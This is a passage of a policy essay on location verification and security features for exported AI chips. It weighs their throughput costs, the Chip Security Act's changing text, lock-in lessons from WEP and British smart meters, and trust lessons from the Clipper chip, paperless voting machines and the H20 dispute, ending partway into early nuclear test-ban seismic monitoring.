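Attestation alone should slow a chip very little. NVIDIA describes it as typically a single check at start-up, which adds no delay to later requests. Even if a location check stopped a chip for one second every hour, which is probably far too pessimistic, it would use less than 0.03% of the chip's time.

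Keeping continuous records of a chip's work could add much more overhead, but researchers have hardly measured it. Suppose a chip pauses to copy 100 gigabytes of data from a training run to the main processor. At 10 gigabytes per second, roughly the speed of the B200's encrypted connection, each copy takes ten seconds. Copying once an hour would use 0.3% of the chip's time, but copying every five minutes would use 3.3%. Developers already save copies of their training runs in case of hardware failure, so the added overhead would be smaller if a Verifier could use those copies.

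The few available figures for chip area and memory use are small. Ansari describes a metering design, not yet built, that would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Confidential computing reserves 700 megabytes of a B200's memory, or about 0.4%.

The Confidential.ai researchers report that the protection does not increase power use and sometimes reduces it because the chip spends more time waiting. But in one test with standard software, power fell by 21% while output fell by 39%, so each token took 29% more energy. With well-tuned software, the energy per token barely changed.

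Estimates of how much protective hardware will slow training can be badly wrong if they are made before the hardware exists. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) imitated the encryption in software because Nvidia had not yet released the driver needed to measure protected training on several chips. Training on four chips took an average of 8.68 times as long as unprotected training. When the Confidential.ai researchers later used Nvidia's own encryption on eight Blackwell chips, training steps took only 11% to 13% longer at normal precision. The two tests used different models, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

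### A cluster of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company owns 100,000 B200s and rents them out all year. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $9.52 per chip-hour in late November. At that price, the company would earn about $8.3 billion.

The company could accept the lost rent or buy enough extra chips to make up for the slowdown. The broker Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 comparable chips costs $5.9 million, including $2.5 million for its share of the building and other infrastructure, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025).

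| Loss of throughput | Lost rent per year | Lost rent over five years | Extra chips needed | Cost of extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $83 million | $420 million | 1,010 | $83 million |
| 5% | $417 million | $2.1 billion | 5,263 | $431 million |

The five-year figures are probably too high, because rents usually fall as chips age. Buying extra chips is cheaper over that period if the company can get them. Running them would probably add little, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

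Replacing all 100,000 chips would cost about $4.7 billion, at $3.4 million per rack, assuming the company had to replace only the computing hardware and not the building. That is 11 times the cost of making up for a 5% slowdown with extra chips, and 57 times the cost for a 1% slowdown. If the feature had a 9% chance of containing a flaw that forced replacement, the expected cost would match the cost of the 5% slowdown. A buyer who looks only at benchmarks could therefore overlook the larger cost of replacement.

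Replacement might cost less in practice. Chips with a broken verification feature can still compute, so the company could sell them to someone who doesn't need verification. If the chips were already three years into a five-year life, the company would lose only about $1.9 billion of their original value. The Verifier could also use off-chip devices instead. By Cankaya's estimates, optical taps inside a data centre of this value would cost roughly $16 million to $120 million, much less than new chips.

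Delay is expensive too. If securing the feature delayed the cluster by a month, the company would miss about $700 million in rent, more than a 5% slowdown would cost in a year. The company would recover some of this by paying for the chips later and using them for longer, but the potential loss helps explain why manufacturers resist security work that delays a launch.

### Whether the features are too costly

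A location check in software should have a negligible effect on speed, and Nvidia's tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, so the SIA's description of the proposed features as "costly" is hard to defend for that feature. The description is more reasonable for protected training, and nobody can yet judge whether it fits continuous records. The industry also expects to lose foreign sales, which benchmarks cannot measure.

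The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act, the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because the law does not count the conditions of an export licence as mandates. It estimates that the Bureau of Industry and Security will need ten more staff, costing $12 million through 2031, and that the bill's duty to provide information will cost companies less than the legal threshold for a major mandate, $214 million a year. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse the mechanisms' costs and recommend cost-effective ones.

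Supporters can reply that buyers already pay for confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a third generation of the technology, for the new Rubin chips. One use is to let an AI company run its secret model on a customer's own machines, which NVIDIA says would protect the model from theft and let the customer keep its data in-house. On this view, the benefits to both companies justify losing a few per cent of throughput.

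Some buyers accept the cost of confidential computing because it protects their own secrets, whereas verification mainly benefits a government or a rival state. These buyers can also limit confidential computing to sensitive workloads, but a verifier would want verification running all the time, including during training, where the measured performance loss is larger. The comparison works best for a feature that serves both purposes, such as attestation, because customers already have a reason to keep it on.

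### Who pays, and who switches it off

The manufacturer initially pays for the engineering, but Nvidia could probably pass much of the cost on to buyers because of its lead in the market. Owners bear the slowdown, and they also pay for replacements unless a contract or law makes someone else responsible. Cloud companies may raise their prices, but those that have to use the feature could lose customers to competitors that don't. Under a treaty, the slowdown could also affect the balance between rivals. If one state's chips lost 12% of their training speed and the other's lost 3%, the first state would have reason to demand compensation or a higher limit on its computing.

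Owners can have a financial reason to turn the feature off even if they have nothing to hide. On the B200, the owner can turn confidential computing off, and in the worst test with standard software, doing so raised output by 64%. The Confidential.ai paper predicts that most operators will give up confidentiality if it halves their throughput. Even if the feature reduced throughput by only 5%, the company with 100,000 chips would gain more than $400 million a year in rent by turning it off.

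Other security settings can end up switched off. When Wang and colleagues measured the overhead of confidential computing on a rented H100, Secure Boot was disabled on their machine. They do not say why, and they acknowledge that their results do not show whether the setup was secure.

A Verifier that requires regular attestations can detect remotely when an owner has switched the protection off. But if many honest owners switched it off to save money, the Verifier would struggle to pick out the few who did so to cheat. The Verifier could make the feature a condition of keeping an export licence, or pay owners for the lost throughput. For the example cluster, compensating for a 1% loss would cost $83 million a year at current rents, and a 5% loss would cost five times as much, so spending on software that reduces the loss could quickly pay for itself.

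## Whether laws and standards written now would fix early designs in place

An early verification design can stay in use long after engineers have built a better one, because owners have paid for chips that contain it, auditors know how to read its reports, and regulations may refer to it. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of events as well as on the merits of each option. Lock-in occurs when replacing the early design becomes too expensive or too slow.

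### How an early design gets ahead

Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Buyers arrive one at a time and choose between designs A and B. Some naturally prefer A and others prefer B, but each design also becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose a buyer thinks B is better by an amount *g*, and each earlier user of a design adds *r* to its value. If *a* people already use A and *b* people use B, the buyer will still choose A when:

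*r*(*a* − *b*) > *g*

Once one design's lead is large enough, even buyers who prefer another design choose it, so the lead keeps growing. For example, suppose a new location check is worth $300 more per chip than the old one, and every 1,000 chips using a design add $1 to its value per chip because its software is better tested and more auditors understand it. A lead of just over 300,000 chips would then keep buyers on the old check.

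The most famous example of an early design becoming fixed is the typewriter keyboard. Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy tests in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the Navy tests were badly controlled and that August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was probably involved in them. In a 1956 government study, retrained typists needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed.

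Arthur's reasoning does not depend on the keyboard example, but the criticism shows that anyone who blames lock-in has to prove both that the old design is worse and that switching is worth the cost. An owner who keeps 100,000 chips with a slightly flawed verification circuit because replacing them would cost $4.7 billion may be making a sensible choice.

Certification can also keep an old design in use. US government agencies generally have to use cryptographic products certified under a standard called FIPS 140. Each certificate covers particular versions of a product, so a manufacturer that fixes a flaw may need a new certificate, and some customers will keep using the flawed version until the fixed one is certified.

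Compatibility should matter less for location checks than it did for keyboard layouts. Chips in Malaysia and Norway can use different methods as long as the regulator can read both results. A treaty would make a design much harder to replace, because either side could refuse the change.

### Wi-Fi's first encryption

In 1997, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) included an encryption method called Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) in its first Wi-Fi standard. WEP combined a secret key, which rarely changed, with a 24-bit number that was supposed to change with each packet of data. There are only about 16.8 million such numbers, so a busy access point sending 1,500-byte packets at 11 megabits per second would use them all in about five hours and then have to repeat them. Comparing two packets encrypted with the same key and number reveals information about their contents.

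Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described this and other flaws in early 2001. In August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a worse one, which let an eavesdropper calculate the secret key after collecting a few million packets. Free software that did this appeared within weeks.

More review before 1997 would probably have caught the repeated numbers, since cryptographers already knew that this kind of cipher was unsafe if its inputs repeated. The August attack relied on a new discovery about the cipher, so a year's delay might not have prevented it. WEP also came from a respected standards body, which counts against TechNet's demand for "Standards Before Statutes".

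Repairing WEP was difficult because people already owned millions of devices with circuits for the old cipher and little spare processing power. The Wi-Fi Alliance, the industry group that certifies products, announced a stopgap called WPA in October 2002 and began certifying products in spring 2003. Many owners could install it as a software or firmware update. WPA kept the old cipher but changed the encryption key for every packet and used a 48-bit counter. Its test for forged packets had to be simple enough for the old processors, and its designers knew the test was weak. To compensate, they made a network shut down for a minute if it detected two forgeries within a minute, which gave attackers a way to interrupt service.

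The IEEE finished the full replacement in June 2004. It used a stronger cipher that much of the old equipment could not run, so many owners had to buy new hardware. The Wi-Fi Alliance made the replacement compulsory for newly certified products in March 2006. The stopgap was adequate in the meantime, since researchers did not publish a practical attack on it until November 2008, and that attack was limited.

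Owners took longer to abandon WEP than engineers took to replace it. Canadian privacy commissioners found that the retailer TJX was still using WEP when intruders began stealing its customers' data in 2005. The intruders took at least 45 million payment card numbers. The payment card industry let merchants keep using WEP until June 2010, almost nine years after the August 2001 attack on the protocol.

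Most AI chips would probably leave service in less than nine years, so a flawed circuit might disappear sooner than WEP did. But WEP lasted partly because manufacturers kept including it in new products to make them work with older ones. A Verifier could make a similar mistake by accepting an insecure type of report from new chips because old chips could produce nothing better. It could avoid this by accepting that type only from listed older chips, and only until a set date.

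### Britain's first smart meters

Britain's smart meters show how a rushed government rollout can lock in an early design even without a security flaw. These meters send gas and electricity readings to the supplier automatically. The government wanted suppliers to offer one to every home by 2020, and planned a national network, run by the Data Communications Company (DCC), that all suppliers could use. The network started late, in November 2016, and suppliers had already been installing first-generation meters that used their own communications systems. When customers changed supplier, the new one often could not read the meter remotely, so customers had to send readings themselves.

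The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, reported in *Rolling out smart meters* (2018) that about 70% of first-generation meters lost their smart functions when the customer switched supplier. About 943,000 meters had lost them by then. The government had wanted to speed up the programme, so suppliers had installed about 7.1 million more first-generation meters than it originally planned.

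The DCC began adding these meters to its network in 2019. It used intermediate systems to translate the network's commands for each type of meter, and suppliers updated the meters' firmware remotely where necessary, so most homes did not need a visit from an engineer. The government had hoped to finish by the end of 2020, but the work was still going on in 2023. Some customers had waited years for functions that their meters' hardware could already provide.

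Other problems will require new equipment. In 2023, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that about 7 million meters would lose their smart functions when the 2G and 3G mobile networks closed, unless someone replaced their communications hardware. The closures are due by 2033.

AI chips change hands too. If each manufacturer ran its own location service, as Nvidia does with Fleet Intelligence, a regulator could lose track of a chip when its owner went bankrupt or sold it to a company outside the scheme. The British repair worked because the meters accepted updates and the DCC could get the information it needed to communicate with them. A regulator that allowed several location services could make a similar repair easier by requiring manufacturers to document how their services communicate and to let an approved successor take them over.

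The British government also stopped counting new first-generation meters towards suppliers' targets after December 2018, or March 2019 for prepayment meters. It had postponed this end date for the old design more than once, and by then the shared network had been running for two years, so the limit came too late to prevent most of the trouble.

### The Chip Security Act's progress

US Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

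Supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-July, senators planned to include it and two other bills on chip exports in a package of changes to the Senate's version, according to *Tech* (2026), a press report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. Democrats had just voted against starting debate on the defence bill, because of its cost and their opposition to the Iran war. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said in November that a consensus in favour of limiting chip exports to China was growing.

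Tim Scott's agreement on 3 December removed the last known obstacle to attaching the three bills. House and Senate leaders had already accepted them, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text and still had to pass it and send it to the president. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act was likely to become law, but its wording could still change.

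### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Huizenga introduced it, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. The table compares that version with the one the committee passed, using the passages Rehman quotes.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year |
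| What the mechanisms must do | Verify a chip's location | Reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a forbidden destination |
| Whether site audits are enough | Not stated | Yes, if Commerce chooses them |
| Deadline for assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years |
| What happens if Commerce finds one appropriate | It must require it within two more years | It may require it within two more years |

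The change from "must" to "may" is smaller than it looks, because even in 2025 Commerce had to require a stronger mechanism only if it had judged one appropriate. It could have avoided the duty by finding none appropriate.

Most of the other changes came early. The House's July 2025 draft of the *Chip Security Act* already had the one-year deadline and counted audits as a chip security mechanism. Its study of stronger mechanisms no longer covered checking what customers compute or changing how illicitly acquired chips function. A month later, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft for the previous year's defence bill, still required Commerce to mandate any enhancements it identified.

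Huizenga offered a still more cautious version for this year's defence bill in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require Commerce to study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. If the law took effect on 1 January 2027, the study would be due in late July, the proposed rules in late September and the final rules at the start of 2028. This schedule is still quick, leaving only about two months between the study and the proposed rules.

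Under the June text, the first study must cover what the mechanisms would cost and which ones would be effective and feasible. Only the later assessments of stronger mechanisms must cover how easily someone could tamper with them, whether they would introduce new vulnerabilities, and how much it would cost to defeat them on a large scale. Opponents of haste have good reason to want those answers before the first rules take effect. Congress could get them about 17 months earlier by adding the questions to the first study.

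### Whether the Act forces immature hardware

These later versions of the Act would not force companies to put new circuits into AI chips within a year. The CAIS Action Fund is right that the bill does not mandate a specific technology, since Commerce could accept audits or written assurances from American companies that keep control of their chips. Even signal timing would have to be feasible when the Act became law. Senator Elizabeth Warren's description, that every exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", is stricter than the actual requirement, which an inventory check could meet without tags.

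The June version adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to hardware. This wording clearly allows checks that use the secret keys already in the chips' silicon, while the July 2025 draft, which referred to a "hardware-based" location check, could have been read to exclude them.

New hardware could still come later as one of the stronger mechanisms. The clause on physical changes covers only location checks, so it would not stop Commerce from requiring, for example, a tamper-resistant enclosure. Neither that clause nor the one on kill switches is a ban. CSIS overstates the protection when it describes an earlier draft as prohibiting features that could degrade cybersecurity. The June version says only that the Act does not direct Commerce to require features that "meaningfully undermine" cybersecurity.

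If the Act took effect at the start of 2027, Commerce could wait until the start of 2031 to impose a hardware requirement after the first assessment. CNAS estimated that hardening existing features would take 18 months to four years, so that schedule would not necessarily be rushed. It would be rushed if Commerce waited until 2030 to choose a design and then required it in every chip within months.

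### Where the Act could still entrench a design

Making the later requirements optional reduces the risk that Commerce will impose bad hardware, but it also makes it easier for a weak first method to stay in use. If smugglers learned in 2029 to defeat a location check that Commerce had accepted, companies that had paid to install it might prefer to keep it, and Commerce would have no clear duty to demand a stronger one. Critics could argue for replacing the check because the Act requires the first mechanisms to provide "reliable verification", but Commerce would decide what counts as reliable.

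The first requirement is limited to techniques feasible on the date of enactment. This protects companies from demands for technology that nobody has built, but if read literally, it could also keep a better technique invented in 2028 out of the basic requirement. Commerce would then have to introduce that technique as an enhancement, after an assessment, or rely on its other powers over exports.

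The 2025 bill directed Commerce to consider each year, for a limited period, whether new mechanisms should replace any of those in the stronger requirements. The June version still calls for yearly assessments, but only of which enhancements would improve the existing mechanisms. Commerce could presumably treat a replacement as an improvement. An explicit duty to consider withdrawing old methods would be safer, because adding a feature is usually easier than admitting that the previous one failed.

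The assessments would also end after a few years. Under the June version, Commerce would make the first one within two years and repeat it annually for three more years, so the last would come around the start of 2032. Commerce would then have two years to require any enhancement it had found. After that, the Act would set no schedule for further upgrades, although Commerce would keep its general powers over exports.

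Export licences could entrench a method more strongly than the technical rules would. Commerce would have to recommend whether chips with security mechanisms could be exported to more countries or under looser rules. It might then relax the rules for chips that used a particular location check. Manufacturers could lose sales if Commerce later withdrew its approval, so they would have a reason to defend the check even after researchers had broken it. Foreign buyers who depended on the licences would also have a reason to defend it.

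The waiver in the June version would not help much if a method had a dangerous security flaw. It lets Commerce suspend requirements when they put American chips at an undue disadvantage against foreign ones and certain other conditions hold, but it does not mention security flaws. Commerce would also have to notify Congress at least 30 days before using it. To act quickly, Commerce would probably have to change its own rules, so those rules should include an emergency procedure for suspending a method and substituting inspections.

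The Act also has features that work against lock-in. Commerce could require different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies, so if one location check failed, chips in other countries might already be using an alternative. The Act specifies no algorithm or circuit, whereas the WEP standard specified a cipher and the length of a number. Commerce's regulations and manufacturers' choices are therefore more likely than the Act itself to fix a poor design in place.

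Commerce could reduce that risk by approving each method for a limited period, perhaps three years, and renewing the approval only after new attempts to break the method. Britain's end date for old meters worked similarly, but Commerce could announce its dates before companies installed anything. Companies would then have little reason to build a method into permanent circuits, because the approval might expire before the chips wore out.

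## Whether a public failure would destroy trust in later designs

Buyers may remember a method's failure for years after a regulator withdraws it. The last step in the objection to haste is that this memory makes people less willing to accept better designs. The case for waiting depends heavily on the size of this damage, which is *d* in the formula for acting early, the share of a later design's value that an unrepaired failure destroys.

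Nobody has measured *d* for verification hardware. Past disputes over a wiretapping chip, voting machines and an Nvidia chip for China give some idea of what makes people lose trust and how long the loss lasts.

### Three kinds of distrust

Some people expect a verification device to break down, raise false alarms or miss a cheater. The right remedy for this worry is to have testers attack the device and to fix the flaws they find, because a better device deserves more confidence.

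Other people suspect that the device spies on its owner. A chip that reports its location might also report what the owner computes. Testing helps less with this suspicion, because testers can catch a device sending secret data but cannot prove that it never will. The owner needs to see everything that leaves the device. In Cankaya's design, the Prover can do this by putting an optical splitter on the Verifier's line.

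The third worry is that the manufacturer or a government will misuse the device. Making a shutdown command work perfectly would not reassure a buyer who fears a foreign shutdown order. Designers can leave out the ability to shut down chips or divide control of it among several parties, as Petrie and Aarne propose for firmware updates. Laws can also restrict its use, but a foreign buyer may not trust them.

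### The Clipper chip

In 1992, the US telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls. According to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), the government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, and AT&T agreed to switch to it. The government announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, in April 1993.

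Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies were each to hold one part of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent the call's encryption key in a locked data field. Police could intercept the field and unlock it after obtaining both parts of the chip's key. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a field that looked valid.

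In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, found that the test for a valid field was too weak. A user could create a false field that the other chip would accept but that would be useless to the police. The New York Times reported this on its front page that June.

The Clipper chip's flaw harmed the government's plan but didn't make customers' calls any less private. A customer who exploited it would even have gained privacy. The flaw therefore gave ordinary buyers little reason to avoid the chip. NVIDIA obscures this when it cites Clipper's flaws as an opening for "malicious parties".

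People had also rejected the chip before they knew of the flaw. Critics immediately asked why criminals would use encryption that the government could read, who would protect the stored keys, and why anyone should trust a secret NSA cipher. Almost all of the roughly 320 public comments on the proposed standard opposed it. In a Time/CNN poll published in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after pollsters described it to them.

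Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist on a government-chosen review team, told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think Blaze's discovery undermined Clipper. The US standards agency, NIST (1994), replied that the system had met its basic design objective and was voluntary, but neither response addressed the concerns of people who disliked that objective.

AT&T was the only company that ever made a full Clipper product. It cost over $1,000, and the government had promised to buy a significant number. Blaze thinks his paper may have sped up the chip's failure, but that the chip would have failed anyway because of the risk of storing everyone's keys and the cost of special hardware. This judgement is more credible because he had some reason to exaggerate his own part.

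Engineers could have fixed the flaw with a stronger test, but the fixed chip would have faced the same opposition. Several more years of testing would not have helped either, because encryption in software was becoming almost free.

For several more years, the government proposed other ways to keep access to keys, then gave up and relaxed its export rules around the end of the decade. Opponents of government access still cite Clipper more than 30 years later. But the distrust did not spread to all secure hardware. Banks later issued billions of smart cards, and computer makers built security chips into ordinary laptops. For a chip-tracking law, Clipper is mostly a warning about government-held keys and features that disable chips, which resemble what people disliked about it.

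### Paperless voting machines

After the disputed Florida recount of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act in October 2002 and provided over $3 billion to improve elections. States that took money to replace punch-card machines had until November 2004 to do so, or until 2006 with a waiver. The commission responsible for voting equipment guidelines did not have its first members until December 2003, and it adopted its first guidelines two years later. By then, many counties had bought touchscreen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory.

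The law required a permanent paper record, and manufacturers met this requirement by having the machines print the contents of their memory after the polls closed. These printouts could not show whether a machine had recorded a vote wrongly.

In July 2003, Tadayoshi Kohno and three colleagues published *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, a study of software that the manufacturer Diebold had left exposed on the internet. They found that voters could cast extra votes and that insiders could do more damage. Maryland, which was buying Diebold machines, commissioned two reviews and kept the machines even though both found serious weaknesses. The legislature voted in 2007 to switch to paper ballots, but funding delays postponed the change until 2016.

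Maryland officials kept using the flawed machines for 13 years despite the public failure, because they had already paid for them. The failure did not make them reject later technology, so Maryland's experience is almost the opposite of what the objection predicts.

In November 2006, about 18,000 ballots in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in a congressional race decided by 369 votes. Federal investigators later found no sign that the machines had malfunctioned, and a confusing screen layout was the most likely cause. But there were no paper ballots to show what voters had intended. A verification system could have the same problem after a false alarm if an honest Prover's only evidence of innocence came from the device under suspicion.

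Florida moved most voters to paper ballots and optical scanners in time for the 2008 election. The scanners were also computers with known flaws. In a 2005 test in Leon County, the security researcher Harri Hursti had changed a scanner's results by altering its memory card. Florida adopted scanners anyway because officials could count the paper ballots by hand if they doubted the machine's count.

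By 2016, about four in five American votes had a paper record, and by 2020 more than nine in ten did. Some states also began to check the result against a random sample of the paper records. If a candidate appears to have won a two-way race by ten percentage points, an audit with at most a 5% chance of approving a wrong result typically needs about 600 ballots, whether 100,000 or ten million people voted. In 2017, Colorado became the first state to run such audits statewide.

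Georgia counted about five million paper ballots by hand after the 2020 presidential election and confirmed the winner, yet polls continued to find that most Republican voters doubted the national result. They distrusted the people running the election as well as the machines, so better machines could not remove their distrust.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 to be weak enough to sell to China under US export rules. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, then began to license sales in July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and asked for an explanation and proof, as Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports.

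According to a fuller translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the Chinese regulator alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors" but did not describe a specific flaw. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking, and unnamed American experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. At the time, the Chip Security Act was a two-month-old bill that no committee had passed.

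The next day, Nvidia denied that its products had back doors allowing remote access or control (Qian 2025, *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*). It then published its "No Backdoors" post, which also opposed building such features in future. The post gave assurances and arguments, but no design documents that a Chinese engineer could check.

Within two weeks, Chinese authorities had told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The emphasis on government and security work fits a real fear of spying, but officials had other motives too. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* relays a Financial Times report that they were angry at Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, for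 saying he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. They responded by pushing companies harder towards Chinese chips. The regulator told large firms to stop new H20 orders until it finished a security review.

The effect on sales is hard to isolate. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter before the dispute because of American restrictions. In August, Nvidia said it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. It sold about $50 million, at most 2.5% of that amount. In its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. The back-door allegation therefore cannot have cost Nvidia more than about $5 billion that quarter, and may have cost it far less.

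Later events suggest that dependence on American suppliers mattered more to Beijing than back doors. The United States later allowed sales of the stronger H200, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending in October 2026. By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). AsiaOne also reports that officials had offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, where Chinese chips still lag, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

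Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, unofficial sellers were asking more than six million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a less powerful Nvidia product. If these companies feared hidden tracking, they evidently wanted the computing power more. But Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the companies' willingness to buy was not enough to keep those shipments going.

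The regulator made its accusation before any tracking mandate existed, and it objected to what the United States might do with a working device. Supporters of early adoption therefore cannot assume that distrust starts only if a device fails, and opponents cannot promise that more testing would prevent it.

### Whether secrecy and control matter more than flaws

These disputes are some evidence that secrecy and one-sided control damage trust more than technical flaws do. Clipper's critics attacked the secret cipher and the government's keys a year before anyone published a flaw. The H20 dispute began without a publicly demonstrated flaw. Florida replaced one kind of flawed machine with another whose results people could check.

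Wi-Fi is a useful comparison because no government controlled it. Researchers publicly and completely broke its first encryption method, yet people kept buying Wi-Fi equipment and eventually moved to better encryption. Similarly, the 2025 attacks on confidential computing have not stopped Nvidia from selling a new generation of it.

Flaws still matter. Voting software was secret and under the manufacturers' control from the start, but most election officials bought it without much protest. Published flaws helped turn a specialists' complaint into new laws. It seems likely that loss of trust often starts with a flaw, while secrecy and control help determine whether a repair can restore it.

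If that is right, some of the distrust that opponents of haste fear should not be counted in *d*. A buyer who objects to American control will object to a well-tested chip in 2032 as much as to a hurried one in 2028, so this distrust lowers the value of both designs and waiting does not avoid it. Only the extra distrust caused by the early failure counts against acting early. For a location check in software that engineers can repair or remove, that extra distrust could well be small.

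The loss of trust could be much larger for a feature that can disable chips. The demonstrations of flaws in Clipper and voting machines were embarrassing, but Clipper's flaw did not expose its customers, and nobody is known to have changed the result of a real American election by hacking a voting machine. If attackers used a mandatory shutdown feature to stop AI services in several countries, people would suffer actual harm from a device their governments had forced on them, and none of these cases shows how long they would remember it. None of the cases involved a treaty either, and states have their own history of failed treaty monitoring.

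### What both sides would need to inspect

A treaty mechanism could avoid much of the secrecy that hurt Clipper if each state chose its own experts and gave them the full design, sample devices to take apart and permission to publish what they found. The choice of experts matters because Clipper's official reviewers convinced few critics. Timing matters too. The NSA let Blaze take home a sample device and publish his results, but only after AT&T had committed to the chip.

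Joint inspection would not catch every flaw, but if someone later found one, both states would have missed it, so neither could easily accuse the other of hiding it. A state might still accuse its rival of planting the flaw, so they would need records of who designed each part.

Election experts have a stricter test called software independence, which Ronald Rivest and John Wack proposed in 2006. A voting system passes if an undetected mistake in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots meet this test if officials keep them safe and audit them. A chip's attestation fails it on its own, because broken firmware could produce a false report that looks perfect. Inspectors' counts or records from network taps could provide the independent evidence that paper ballots provide in elections. A public break of the chip would then be a setback, but the Verifier could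 still judge whether the Prover had complied.

Nvidia published the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent, which was a small step towards openness, but customers still have to trust the chip's closed firmware, Nvidia's cloud service and the company's future decisions.

Export controls are harder to make acceptable because they are one-sided by design. The United States wants to find chips that reach China in violation of its rules, and it is unlikely to give Chinese experts a say in how the location check works or show them its weak points. It can offer more to buyers in countries such as Malaysia, including independent audits and a legal ban on using the location system to shut chips down.

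Export-control features may be hard to turn into treaty verification. Even if the hardware worked well, China might see it as the system Washington built to police Chinese access to chips. Reusing the design would save engineering time, but China would probably find it easier to accept separate devices that both states had helped design.

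## Whether failed monitoring discredited or improved arms control verification

Governments have used instruments to check arms agreements since the Cold War, and some of those instruments worked much less well than their supporters had claimed. If public failures usually ruin the prospects of later designs, the history of arms control should show it. Four cases are especially useful: the detection of underground nuclear tests, inspections in Iraq, a device for checking plutonium from warheads, and tamper-indicating seals.

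### A test ban that relied on one explosion

In July 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to work out how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They expected to detect most explosions in the air or the sea. Underground tests were harder, because the only sign of a deep one at a distance is its seismic waves, and earthquakes produce those too. The experts had data from a single underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield of 1.7 kilotons. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

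After seven weeks the experts recommended a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. Analysts would tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground should first rise at every distant station, while an earthquake should make it drop at some of them. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an insider's account from the CIA, the experts expected to identify at least 90% of disturbances as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors might have to visit the sites of up to 100 unexplained disturbances a year.

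This promise lasted about four months. In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada. Their seismic signals were only about 60% as large as the Rainier data had suggested, and the first movement was harder to see. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, officials learned on 30 December that the Geneva claims about five kilotons "apply more nearly to about 20 KT".

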